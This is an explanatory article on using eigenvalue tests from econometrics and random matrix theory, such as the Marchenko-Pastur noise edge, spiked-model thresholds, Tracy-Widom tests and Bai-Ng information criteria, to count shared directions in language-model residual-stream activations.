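# Counting shared directions in neural network activations with eigenvalue tests

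## What do these tests count in a language model?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To do this, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and updates that list at each layer. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of such networks, treat these vectors as points in a space and look for directions that carry meaning. They often want to know how many directions reflect real structure rather than noise.

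Econometricians have a similar problem with large panels of economic series, where prices, output and employment rise and fall together and a few common influences may explain most of the joint movement. To count those influences, they developed tests based on the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The same tests run on activations without code changes, but the resulting count needs careful interpretation.

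### Activations, covariance and eigenvalues

The activations at issue come from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

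hₗ = h₀ + Σₖ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), with k running from 1 to l,

where h₀ is the embedding, the attention blocks mostly move information between tokens, and the MLP blocks transform each token's vector separately. The vector has N coordinates: hundreds in small models, tens of thousands in large ones, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Suppose a researcher runs text through the model and records the stream at one layer for T tokens. The vectors are the rows of a T × N matrix X. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million such rows in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. The researcher then subtracts each column's mean from X and computes the covariance matrix S = X′X / T. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Each eigenvector of S is a direction in activation space, and its eigenvalue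 is the variance of the data along that direction. The activation spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, and their sum is the total variance.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates, and four tokens have centred activations (4, 2), (2, 4), (−4, −2) and (−2, −4). Each coordinate has variance 10, and their covariance is 8. The covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 18 along the diagonal where both coordinates rise together and an eigenvalue of 2 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. So 90 percent of the variance lies along a single direction, even though the two coordinates have equal variance.

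### The factor model

A factor is an unobserved variable that moves many series at once, as the business cycle does. In the model that Bai and Ng (2020), in *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions*, set out, every entry of the panel is a weighted sum of r factors plus noise:

xₜᵢ = bᵢ₁fₜ₁ + … + bᵢᵣfₜᵣ + eₜᵢ

Here fₜₖ is the value of factor k at date t, the loading bᵢₖ is how strongly series i responds to it, and eₜᵢ is the noise, which econometricians call the idiosyncratic component. The covariance matrix likewise splits into the covariance of the noise and a common part, whose rank r the tests estimate.

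| Economic panel | Activations |
|---|---|
| Series, such as industrial production (N) | Coordinate of the residual stream (N) |
| Date (T) | Token position (T) |
| Common factor, such as the business cycle (r) | Influence on many coordinates, such as whether the text is prose or code (r) |
| Loading of a series on a factor | Weight of a coordinate in a direction |
| Movement peculiar to one series or a few | What remains of the activation without the factors |

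The match is imperfect in places. Unlike an index of industrial production, a coordinate of the residual stream may have no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

A strict factor model requires noise that is uncorrelated across series. Economic data rarely meet this requirement, so Bai and Ng use an approximate factor model, which allows weak correlation in the noise and separates factors from noise by eigenvalue size. As N grows, the r eigenvalues of the common part grow without limit, while every eigenvalue of the noise part stays below a fixed bound.

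For example, a factor with variance 1 might affect all 4,096 coordinates with a loading of 0.1, while each coordinate also has independent noise with variance 1. The factor accounts for about 1 percent of each coordinate's variance, too little to notice by looking at two or three coordinates. These small contributions add up in the full covariance matrix, where the largest eigenvalue is 4,096 × 0.01 + 1, or about 42, and all the others equal 1. With twice as many coordinates, the largest eigenvalue would be about 83.

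The r factors that a test counts need not correspond to r separate meanings. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) note in *From Directions to Regions* that any rotation of the loadings gives the same covariance, so the data determine the subspace that the factors span but not the individual axes within it. They split the space of residual-stream activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions and fitted a small factor model in each. They set the number of factors per region to 10, as a compromise between detail and computation, rather than estimating it.

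The number r also does not count features in the usual interpretability sense. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more features than the activation space has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of a million features on activations with 4,096 coordinates. The covariance matrix of those activations has at most 4,096 non-zero eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue test could not return a count above 4,096.

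### Shared across what?

The claim that a model has r shared directions can be about coordinates, texts or models, and each version needs different evidence.

In econometrics, a shared direction is one that loads on many coordinates. A large eigenvalue suggests such a direction but does not prove that there is one. For example, a stream could have one coordinate with a variance of about 42 and 4,095 others with a variance of 1 each, all uncorrelated. Its spectrum would be identical to that of the one-factor example above, but its top direction would involve only one coordinate. Economists can add more series to the panel and see whether the eigenvalue keeps growing. A trained model has a fixed N, so a researcher also has to inspect the eigenvector.

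A direction may also recur across texts, though a contrast between prose and code could dominate the spectrum of a mixed collection and be absent from a collection of novels. To check for recurrence, one can compute the leading directions separately on two bodies of text and measure the angles between the subspaces they span. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, do this for small networks trained on prediction tasks. For each half of the data, they keep enough eigenvectors to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 95 percent, and report the cosine of the smallest angle between the two subspaces. This score can overstate the overlap because it reaches 1 if the subspaces share a single direction, and two subspaces that each have more than half the dimensions of the full space must share one whatever the data. Reporting all the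 angles would be more informative.

Recurrence across models is harder to establish, because coordinate 17 of one model has no counterpart in another and N may differ. Two models can process the same text, however, so a comparison has to be based on whether their factors take similar values on the same passages. The comparison is easier for related models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) analyses average activations for several hundred roles that a model can play, and finds nearly identical principal components (the leading eigenvectors) in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B. But the instruction-tuned version was trained from the base version, and both processed text that the tuned version had written. The result is therefore good evidence that the directions survive further training, but weak evidence that separately trained models share them.

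### Variance and effect on the output

None of these claims implies that a direction matters for what the model writes. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) tested this on GPT-2, a small model with 768 coordinates, by projecting its activations onto the leading principal components and discarding the rest. Keeping only eight components preserved about 95 percent of the variance but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token, from 47 to 3,441. With 256 components and about 99.9 percent of the variance, perplexity was still 145. Similarly, in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues had to restore 96.9 percent of the residual stream's dimensions to recover 99 percent of the prediction quality lost by deleting the activations.

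Salfati's explanation is less convincing than the measurement. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, reports roughly equal sensitivity in all directions, and concludes that importance is spread widely. But if sensitivity were equal in all directions, importance would be just as concentrated as variance.

Other work distinguishes variance from function without deleting anything. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that learned an easy and a hard classification, and whose final layer reads out both in the same way. In the layer before, the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one about 5 percent. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measures the angle between the direction that predicts the next token and the main axes of variance, and reports 73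 to 82 degrees at the final layer. Random directions in a space this large are close to perpendicular anyway, so these angles indicate weak alignment but do not establish that training reduced the alignment.

An eigenvalue test can miss a direction that the model's output depends on and count one that barely affects the output. Only an intervention on the activations can show how much a direction affects the output.

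### How researchers choose a rank now

Most interpretability work uses one of four simpler rules in place of a factor test.

The most common test keeps the fewest components that together explain a chosen percentage of the variance. The percentage varies from paper to paper. *The Assistant Axis* uses 70 percent and needs 4 to 19 components for its roles. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses 98 percent in one analysis and calls the result the number of effective dimensions. In the two-coordinate example, raising the threshold from 80 to 95 percent increases the count from one direction to two.

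Others apply a fixed cut to the singular values of the activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of S's eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues count the singular values above 1 percent of the largest, a threshold that matches the precision of the number format bfloat16. Every direction of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream passes. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, also use a cut of 0.01, on the instruction-tuned version of that model, and keep 57 to 63 directions out of 4,096. This gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two versions, because Venkatesh and Kurapath decomposed the covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values, so small values fall further below the largest. They also used 200 prompts with one vector for each, so no rule could have found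 more than 200 directions.

The participation ratio avoids a cut-off altogether. With λⱼ for the j-th eigenvalue,

PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio (PR) equals D, and adding a tiny eigenvalue hardly changes it. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) therefore call it a soft count in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Small samples can lower the ratio substantially. When every coordinate is recorded, their approximation reduces to 1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/T + 1/PR(true), where T is the number of samples, so a true value of 500 measured on 500 sentences comes out at about 250. They correct this by removing the terms that pair a data point with itself from the averages. Measurement noise can raise the ratio instead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) computes it on token vectors averaged over contexts,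 and shows that estimation error inflates the result by adding roughly equal variance in every direction. It corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between them, since independent errors do not correlate.

The entropy-based effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007, starts from the singular values σⱼ and turns them into shares:

pⱼ = σⱼ / Σ σₖ, effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

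The sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which is highest when all are equal. The effective rank also equals r for r equal singular values, and *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) notes that it never exceeds the exact rank. Researchers compute it in different ways. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, calculate it for each batch of data and average the results, while *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) averages the spectra, then calculates a single value.

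The two formulas can give very different results. For the two-coordinate example, PR is 1.22 and the effective rank is 1.75. If 4,096 eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, PR is about 48 and the effective rank is about 3,140. PR squares the eigenvalues, so the largest ones get most of the weight, while the effective rank takes their square roots, which gives the many small ones more weight. Both are valid measures of how evenly the variance is spread.

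PR and the effective rank are not tests either, because neither compares the data with a null, a description of the spectrum expected without the structure being sought. Pure noise with equal variance in 4,096 independent coordinates contains no factors, but both measures give it a dimension of 4,096, the highest value possible. Adding the single factor from the earlier example raises the number of factors from zero to one but lowers PR to about 2,923 and the effective rank to about 4,089.

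*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) offers a partial test. It counts the components that explain 90 percent of the variance among activations for different software tools, then repeats the count on random points and on matched prompts. The factor tests build a comparison with noise into the count itself, several of them by comparing eigenvalues with the noise edge, the upper end of the band of eigenvalues that noise alone produces.

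## When does an eigenvalue stand out from pure noise?

Pure noise still produces some sample eigenvalues that are much larger than others. Sample eigenvalues are those of the covariance matrix S computed from T tokens, while population eigenvalues are those of the covariance matrix that an unlimited supply of tokens would give. If the N coordinates are independent and all have variance σ², every population eigenvalue equals σ², but the sample eigenvalues differ from one another. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, drew ten observations of ten such coordinates with variance 1 and obtained sample eigenvalues from 0.003 to 3.07.

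### The spread of noise eigenvalues

The eigenvalues spread out because the eigenvectors are chosen using the sample itself. Along a direction fixed in advance, the sample variance is close to the true variance, with a standard error of about 0.011 when σ² = 1 and T = 16,384. But the leading eigenvector is the direction with the largest sample variance, and in 4,096 dimensions chance raises the sample variance along some directions far above 1. The total sample variance hardly changes, so the sample variance along other directions must fall below 1.

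Marchenko and Pastur worked out the shape of this spread in 1967. Suppose N and T both grow while their ratio γ = N/T approaches a fixed value of at most 1. The histogram of sample eigenvalues then approaches the density

f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγσ²x), for x between a = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b = σ²(1 + √γ)²

The upper limit b is the noise edge. In pure noise, no eigenvalue exceeds b in the limit, as Baik and Silverstein (2004) note in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. If γ is above 1, there are fewer tokens than coordinates and the surplus eigenvalues are zero, but the formula for the edge does not change.

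When there are as many tokens as coordinates, the noise eigenvalues range from 0 to four times the true variance, σ². With N = 4,096 coordinates and T = 16,384 tokens, γ = N/T = 0.25, and the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25 when σ² = 1. The largest is then nine times the smallest, even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

### The detection threshold

Johnstone also proposed a simple way to add structure to the noise, the spiked model, in which all population eigenvalues equal σ² except for a few larger ones, the spikes. Take σ² = 1 and a single spike of size ℓ. One might expect any ℓ above 1 to become visible in a large enough data set. But if N grows along with T, a small spike stays hidden. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the largest sample eigenvalue leaves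 the bulk only if

ℓ > 1 + √γ

and that it then settles at

λ = ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

Below the threshold, the sample eigenvalue converges to the noise edge, just as it would without a spike. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data. Baik and Silverstein's proof covers real and complex data, Gaussian or not, as long as the underlying independent variables have finite fourth moments.

Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, give a heuristic derivation, and an argument of the same kind shows where the threshold comes from. The sample variance along the spike's own direction is close to ℓ. By chance, the data along that direction also correlate slightly with the data along each noise eigenvector, and every such correlation pushes the top eigenvalue up a little. If the noise eigenvalues are sⱼ, the pushes add up to

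λ = ℓ + (ℓ/T) Σ sⱼ/(λ − sⱼ)

As λ decreases towards the noise edge at (1 + √γ)², the sum divided by T rises to a limit of √γ, so the right-hand side equals ℓ(1 + √γ) at the edge. The equation has a solution above the edge only if ℓ(1 + √γ) is larger than (1 + √γ)², which means ℓ must be larger than 1 + √γ.

For N = 4,096 and T = 16,384, the threshold is 1.5. A spike of 2 appears as an eigenvalue of 2.5, and the extra 0.5 is the sum of 4,095 small chance correlations. With a spike of 1.4, the top eigenvalue is 2.25, the same as for pure noise. The threshold is well inside the noise band, so a spike smaller than the noise edge of 2.25 can still show up. For instance, a spike of 1.6 appears at about 2.27.

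A factor that loads equally on all 4,096 coordinates needs to explain only about 1/8,000 of each coordinate's variance to reach the threshold.

These formulas are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they are accurate for matrices far smaller than a language model's. Baik and Silverstein simulated spikes of 3 and 4 with N = 1,000 and T = 2,000, for which the formulas predict sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. A Gaussian sample gave 3.78 and 4.59, and a sample of ±1 variables gave 3.76 and 4.67. With N = 100 and T = 200, a Gaussian sample still gave 3.55 and 4.66.

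### How far the sample direction is from the true one

Even when a spike clears the threshold, the sample eigenvector may point well away from the true direction. The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two, and above the threshold it approaches

(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1))

Below the threshold it approaches zero. Paul (2007) analysed this transition for real Gaussian data in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*.

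For the spike of 2, the squared overlap between the eigenvector and the true direction is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, an angle of about 39 degrees. The other 40 percent of the eigenvector's squared length is noise, which Johnstone and Paul describe as spread evenly over all the remaining directions. Anyone who interprets such an eigenvector, or adds it to the activations to change the model's behaviour, is using a noisy estimate of the true direction.

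Estimation error also affects comparisons between texts. Suppose two independent samples of 16,384 tokens contain the same spike of 2. Each sample eigenvector has a cosine of √0.6 with the true direction, and their errors are unrelated, so the cosine between the two eigenvectors is only about 0.6. A low overlap between samples can therefore come from estimation error alone. This hardly matters for large spikes. For the factor with a loading of 0.1 on all 4,096 coordinates, whose population eigenvalue is about 42, the sample eigenvector has a squared cosine of 0.994 with the true direction.

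### The Tracy-Widom test

In a finite sample the largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates around the edge, and a formal test needs to know by how much. Johnstone showed that for independent Gaussian noise with σ² = 1, the largest eigenvalue of S has approximately the distribution of m + sW, where

m = (√(T − 1) + √N)² / T

s = (√(T − 1) + √N)(1/√(T − 1) + 1/√N)^(1/3) / T

and W follows the Tracy-Widom law of order 1. This law has no elementary formula, but its percentiles are in tables: W falls below 0.98 with probability 95 percent and below 2.02 with probability 99 percent. The approximation is good even for tiny matrices. In 10,000 simulated 5 × 5 cases, 94.8 percent of the largest eigenvalues fell below the 95 percent point.

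With N = 4,096 and T = 16,384, m is 2.2499 and s is 0.0034, so the cut-off is 2.253 at the 5 percent level and 2.257 at the 1 percent level. The fluctuations in matrices of this size are so small that the test amounts to checking whether an eigenvalue lies above the noise edge.

To count spikes, a researcher first compares the largest eigenvalue with the cut-off. If it is above the cut-off, it counts as a spike, and the researcher compares the second eigenvalue with the cut-off for N − 1 coordinates, continuing until an eigenvalue falls short. Johnstone proved that these later comparisons are conservative, because in a model with r spikes the next eigenvalue tends to be smaller than the largest eigenvalue of pure noise in N − r coordinates. The noise variance is rarely known, so the researcher must estimate it from the remaining eigenvalues, which is simple only if those eigenvalues come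 from noise of equal variance.

Johnstone applied the test to 162 recordings of one speech sound, each described by its power at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues stood out by eye. The fourth was 3,447, against a 99 percent cut-off of 1,768, and the test kept rejecting the null hypothesis down to the twelfth. Johnstone concluded that the data depart from equal variance in those directions. This is a weaker claim than saying the recordings have twelve sources of variation.

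The test also assumes that observations are independent and include no extreme values, but neighbouring tokens in a text depend on one another and a few activations are enormous.

### Spikes near and below the threshold

Below the threshold, a test based on the largest eigenvalue is useless in the limit, because it rejects as often with a spike as without one. But a small spike slightly changes the whole distribution of eigenvalues, and a likelihood ratio test that uses all of them can detect this change. Several researchers had taken the failure of the largest-eigenvalue test to mean that no test based on eigenvalues could reliably detect such spikes. In *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013) call the phrase "impossibility threshold" overly pessimistic.

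According to their formula, the best possible 5 percent test with γ = 0.25 detects a spike of 1.4 about 11 percent of the time and a spike of 1.49 about 28 percent of the time. This gain over the 5 percent false positive rate is small, and it is of limited use in interpretability work because the leading sample eigenvector gives no information about the direction of a spike below the threshold.

Even the size of a spike is hard to estimate near the threshold. Well above it, the sample eigenvalue is approximately normally distributed, so the spike of 2 would appear between about 2.46 and 2.54 in 95 percent of samples. The usual confidence intervals for ℓ rely on this approximation. *How weak are weak factors?* (Bykhovskaya, Gorin and Sodin, 2025) shows that these intervals fail near the threshold, where one version becomes infinitely wide even though the spread of simulated estimates stays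 finite. The paper replaces the normal distribution with one that works for spikes of any size, and tabulates its percentiles. If the resulting interval for a spike includes the detection threshold, the spike's direction may not be recoverable.

### What more tokens do

Researchers can easily collect many tokens, so they can make γ very small. With N = 4,096 and a million tokens, γ is about 0.0041, so the noise edge falls to about 1.13 and the threshold to 1.064. With 10 million tokens, the number Wang and colleagues collected, the edge is about 1.04, and a direction with just over 2 percent more variance than the rest would pass the threshold.

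This precision helps only if the noise has equal variance in every direction to within a few percent. Suppose there are no factors, and the 4,096 coordinates are uncorrelated with variances spaced evenly between 0.8 and 1.2, so the average is still 1. With 16,384 tokens, about a dozen sample eigenvalues would exceed the noise edge of 2.25. With a million tokens, several hundred would exceed 1.13. Each of those rejections is correct, since the variances do differ, but the count would keep growing with the sample size until it included most of the coordinates with above-average variance.

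In other settings more text does not lower the threshold all the way to 1. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) analyses an idealised model in which every token in the vocabulary has a fixed random embedding, the tokens fall into two classes, and each observation is a weighted average of the embeddings in one sequence. Because the same embeddings recur, their noise does not average out as the number of sequences grows. The bulk no longer follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, and the signal has to pass two thresholds. The first depends on the number of sequences. The second requires the ratio of signal to noise variance to exceed δ + √δ however much text there is, where δ is the number of coordinates divided by the size of the vocabulary. With 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the ratio has to exceed about 0.21. The model leaves out everything that a transformer's layers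 do to the embeddings, so this number can't be used as an estimate for the residual stream. But the model does show that a million tokens of text can contain fewer than a million independent draws of noise.

### Fixed spikes and growing factors

In the spiked model as Johnstone and Paul use it, the spikes stay the same size as N grows. But if a factor is pervasive, meaning that it affects a substantial share of all coordinates, its eigenvalue grows in proportion to N. Bernstein, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models*. The following table compares a spike that stays at 2 with a factor that has a loading of 0.1 on every coordinate, with T fixed at 16,384 and the noise variance at 1.

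| N | Noise edge | Spike of 2: sample eigenvalue | Spike of 2: squared overlap | Factor: sample eigenvalue | Factor: squared overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 42.2 | 0.994 |
| 8,192 | 2.91 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 83.4 | 0.994 |
| 16,384 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 165.8 | 0.994 |

As coordinates are added, the fixed spike's eigenvalue falls into the range of the noise eigenvalues, while the factor's eigenvalue rises further above them. The estimate of the factor's direction does not become more accurate, however. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with T fixed and N growing, the squared sine of the angle between a sample eigenvector and the space spanned by the factors approaches 1/(1 + R), where R is T times the factor's variance per coordinate divided by the noise variance per coordinate. Here R is about 164, which gives an error of 0.006 and the overlap of 0.994 in the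 table. Only more tokens would reduce this error. *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (2015) gives a matching limit when the sample size also grows. With several factors, the sample eigenvectors are also rotated within the space of the factors, and Bernstein and colleagues show that the size of this additional error cannot be determined from the data alone.

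The Marchenko-Pastur edge in its simple form requires equal variances, while *Large Covariance Estimation through Elliptical Factor Models* (2015) only requires the noise eigenvalues to lie between two positive constants. By that definition, the coordinates with variances between 0.8 and 1.2 contain no factors, no matter how many of their eigenvalues a noise test rejects.

*Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (2021), a later version of Bai and Ng's paper, also allows intermediate factors, whose eigenvalues grow with N but more slowly than N. Bykhovskaya and colleagues call these factors semi-strong and reserve "weak" for those that stay near the detection threshold. They reviewed about 120 papers that used factor models or related techniques in five leading economics journals between 2015 and 2025, and found that the vast majority assumed strong factors without checking.

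We cannot tell which kind is present from a single spectrum, because it is computed at only one value of N. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) finds a few very large eigenvalues in a panel of financial returns and takes them as support for pervasive factors. Their clear separation from the rest does not show that they would grow if more series were added.

The spiked model is therefore useful for testing whether a sample contains directions that noise of equal variance cannot explain, and the result depends on the number of tokens. The factor model is used to count the influences that reach a substantial share of all coordinates, and a cut-off just above the noise edge is lower than that count requires. Any cut-off that eventually exceeds the largest noise eigenvalue and grows more slowly than N gives the correct number of pervasive factors as N and T go to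 infinity, but two such cut-offs can give very different counts at N = 4,096.

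## How do information criteria choose the number of factors?

The best-known cut-off of this kind comes from *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (Bai and Ng, 2002). The paper presents it as an information criterion, a score that adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of misfit. A researcher computes the score for each possible number of factors and chooses the number with the lowest score.

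### The criterion

Suppose a researcher fits k factors to the data by principal components. The residual variance V(k) is the average squared difference between an entry of the data matrix and its fitted value. In their 2020 paper, Bai and Ng point out that the fit depends only on the eigenvalues. With λⱼ for the j-th sample eigenvalue,

V(k) = (1/N) Σ λⱼ, summed over all j > k

Every added factor lowers V(k), even one fitted to pure noise, so the misfit alone would always favour the largest k. The criterion therefore adds a penalty for each factor:

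IC(k) = ln V(k) + k·g(N,T)

Bai and Ng propose three versions of g:

- IC₁: g = ((N + T)/NT) · ln(NT/(N + T))
- IC₂: g = ((N + T)/NT) · ln min(N, T)
- IC₃: g = ln min(N, T) / min(N, T)

The estimate is the k with the lowest IC(k) between 0 and an upper bound, kmax, that the researcher sets. The bound is needed because V(k) reaches zero when k equals N, so its logarithm, and therefore IC(k), goes to minus infinity whatever the penalty.

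The earlier factor has a loading of 0.1 on all 4,096 coordinates. With noise of variance 1 and a million tokens, the penalty in IC₂ is about 0.0020 per factor. The score with no factors is 0.0100. Adding the first component, which has an eigenvalue of about 42, lowers the score to 0.0018. The second has an eigenvalue of at most about 1.13, so adding it reduces ln V by less than 0.0003. This is smaller than the penalty, so the score rises to 0.0036. The score is lowest at k = 1, the correct number.

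Bai and Ng also define three PC criteria, which use V(k) instead of its logarithm and multiply the penalty by an estimate of the noise variance. In practice that estimate is V(kmax), so the number of factors these criteria choose depends more directly on kmax.

### The implied cut-off

The criterion can be rewritten as a cut-off for eigenvalues. Going from k − 1 to k factors lowers the score if ln V(k − 1) − ln V(k) is larger than g. Since V(k − 1) equals V(k) + λₖ/N, this means

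ln(1 + λₖ / Σ λⱼ) > g, with the sum over j > k

For small g, ln(1 + x) is close to x, and the condition becomes λₖ > g · Σ λⱼ. In IC₂ with N smaller than T, g equals (1 + N/T) · ln N / N, so the criterion keeps direction k if

λₖ > (1 + N/T) · ln N · (Σ λⱼ / N)

The last bracketed term is close to the average of the later eigenvalues when k is much smaller than N. For N = 4,096 and a million tokens, the multiplier in front of it is 1.004 × 8.318, or about 8.4. A direction therefore counts if its variance is more than about 0.2 percent of the combined variance of all later directions.

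The next table gives this multiple for all three criteria at N = 4,096, next to the noise edge for noise of variance 1.

| Tokens (T) | Noise edge | IC₁ | IC₂ | IC₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4.00 | 15.2 | 16.6 | 8.3 |
| 16,384 | 2.25 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.13 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.04 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

As the number of tokens grows, the cut-offs level off at ln N, which is 8.3, so the factor count does not keep rising as it can in a noise test. For the earlier coordinates with variances between 0.8 and 1.2, the criterion returns zero factors at a million tokens.

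The drawback is that the criterion leaves out directions that are clearly distinguishable from noise. With a million tokens, a spike of 2 is far above the noise edge of 1.13 but far below the cut-off. A factor with equal loadings on all coordinates has to explain about 0.18 percent of each coordinate's variance to be counted.

The cut-off also changes with k, because it depends on the remaining variance. If the first ten directions account for half of the total variance, the eleventh needs an eigenvalue only about 4.2 times the overall average to be counted. On a power-law spectrum, the cut-off therefore keeps falling as k increases.

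The earlier stream with one high-variance coordinate would also yield one factor, although its coordinates share nothing. In their simulations, Bai and Ng standardise every series to variance 1 before computing eigenvectors, which would remove that false factor.

### Two conditions for consistency

Bai and Ng prove that the estimate equals the true r with probability approaching 1 as N and T both grow, if r is at most kmax and the penalty meets two conditions:

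(i) g(N,T) → 0

(ii) min(N, T) · g(N,T) → ∞

The first condition, that the penalty shrinks to zero, keeps the criterion from missing factors. Adding component k lowers V by λₖ/N. For a pervasive factor, this reduction approaches a positive constant, so it eventually exceeds the penalty.

The second condition prevents the criterion from counting noise. The largest gain expected from a noise component is the noise edge divided by N, σ²(1/√N + 1/√T)², which is at most 4σ²/min(N, T). The penalty has to shrink more slowly than this bound. Bai and Ng's proof also covers noise with unequal variances and weak correlation across series and dates, and it doesn't restrict the ratio of N to T.

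The guarantee applies only to factors whose eigenvalues keep growing with N. *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (2026) analyzes a case where differencing the data leaves the last factor with a bounded eigenvalue. That factor's contribution to the fit then shrinks like 1/N, faster than the penalty, so the criterion omits it with probability approaching 1.

### Why AIC and BIC fail

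The standard information criteria in time-series work are Akaike's (AIC), with a penalty of 2/T per factor, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC), with a penalty of ln T / T. If the values of the factors were known, each series would be an ordinary regression with T observations, and Bai and Ng note that BIC would find the right number of factors. But the researcher has to estimate the factors from the N series, and the estimation error depends on N as well as T.

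AIC violates the second condition at every panel size, because min(N, T) · 2/T never exceeds 2. BIC violates it when T is much larger than N, as is usual for activations. With N = 4,096 and a million tokens, BIC's implied cut-off is about 0.06 times the average later eigenvalue, and AIC's is about 0.008 times. Even the smallest eigenvalue of pure noise is about 0.88 times the average at this size, so both criteria would count every direction up to the bound.

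Using the number of coordinates as the sample size solves this problem. A BIC penalty of ln N / N equals the IC₃ penalty whenever N is the smaller dimension. BIC is also consistent in some settings outside large panels. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) studies BIC in exploratory factor analysis and describes Bai and Ng's large-panel setting as fundamentally different.

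### Simulations

Bai and Ng tested the criteria on about thirty panel sizes, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each and an upper bound of 8. They drew factors, loadings and noise from normal distributions. In the base case, the factors and the noise contribute equally to the variance. These are the average estimates when the true number is five:

| N | T | IC₂ | AIC (2/T) | BIC (ln T / T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
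| 100 | 40 | 4.68 | 8.00 | 5.17 |
| 100 | 60 | 4.94 | 8.00 | 5.07 |
| 200 | 100 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

IC₂ is close to exact once both dimensions reach about 40. Even at 100 × 40, its estimates average 1.00 when there is one true factor and 3.00 when there are three. In the panel with 60 series and 2,000 dates, which is closest in shape to activation data, BIC selects the maximum number of factors allowed.

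In the smallest panels, all the criteria return the upper bound, kmax, whether the true number of factors is one, three or five. A 10 × 100 panel has only ten eigenvalues. With eight components, only the two smallest eigenvalues contribute to V(8), so it is tiny and its large negative logarithm outweighs the penalty. An estimate equal to kmax is therefore a warning that the search stopped before the criterion reached a minimum.

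Stronger noise makes the criterion select too few factors. When the noise has twice the combined variance of the five factors, IC₂ selects an average of 2.61 factors for 100 × 60 data and 4.90 for 200 × 100 data. Correlation between the noise in different series can make it select too many.

Bai and Ng also applied the criteria to monthly returns on 4,883 US stocks over 60 months, allowing at most 15 factors. IC₁, IC₂ and the corresponding PC criteria all gave two factors.

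None of these simulations has more than five factors, so they are weak evidence about a model whose activations might have dozens.

### The free constant

If a penalty g meets both conditions, so does c·g for any positive constant c. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer a cut-off of 8.4 to one of 4.2 or 84 at N = 4,096. *Estimating Number of Factors by Adjusted Eigenvalues Thresholding* (2019) reports a similar observation by the econometrician Alexei Onatski, who contrasted Bai and Ng's threshold, which leaves room for choice, with the sharp threshold in his own method.

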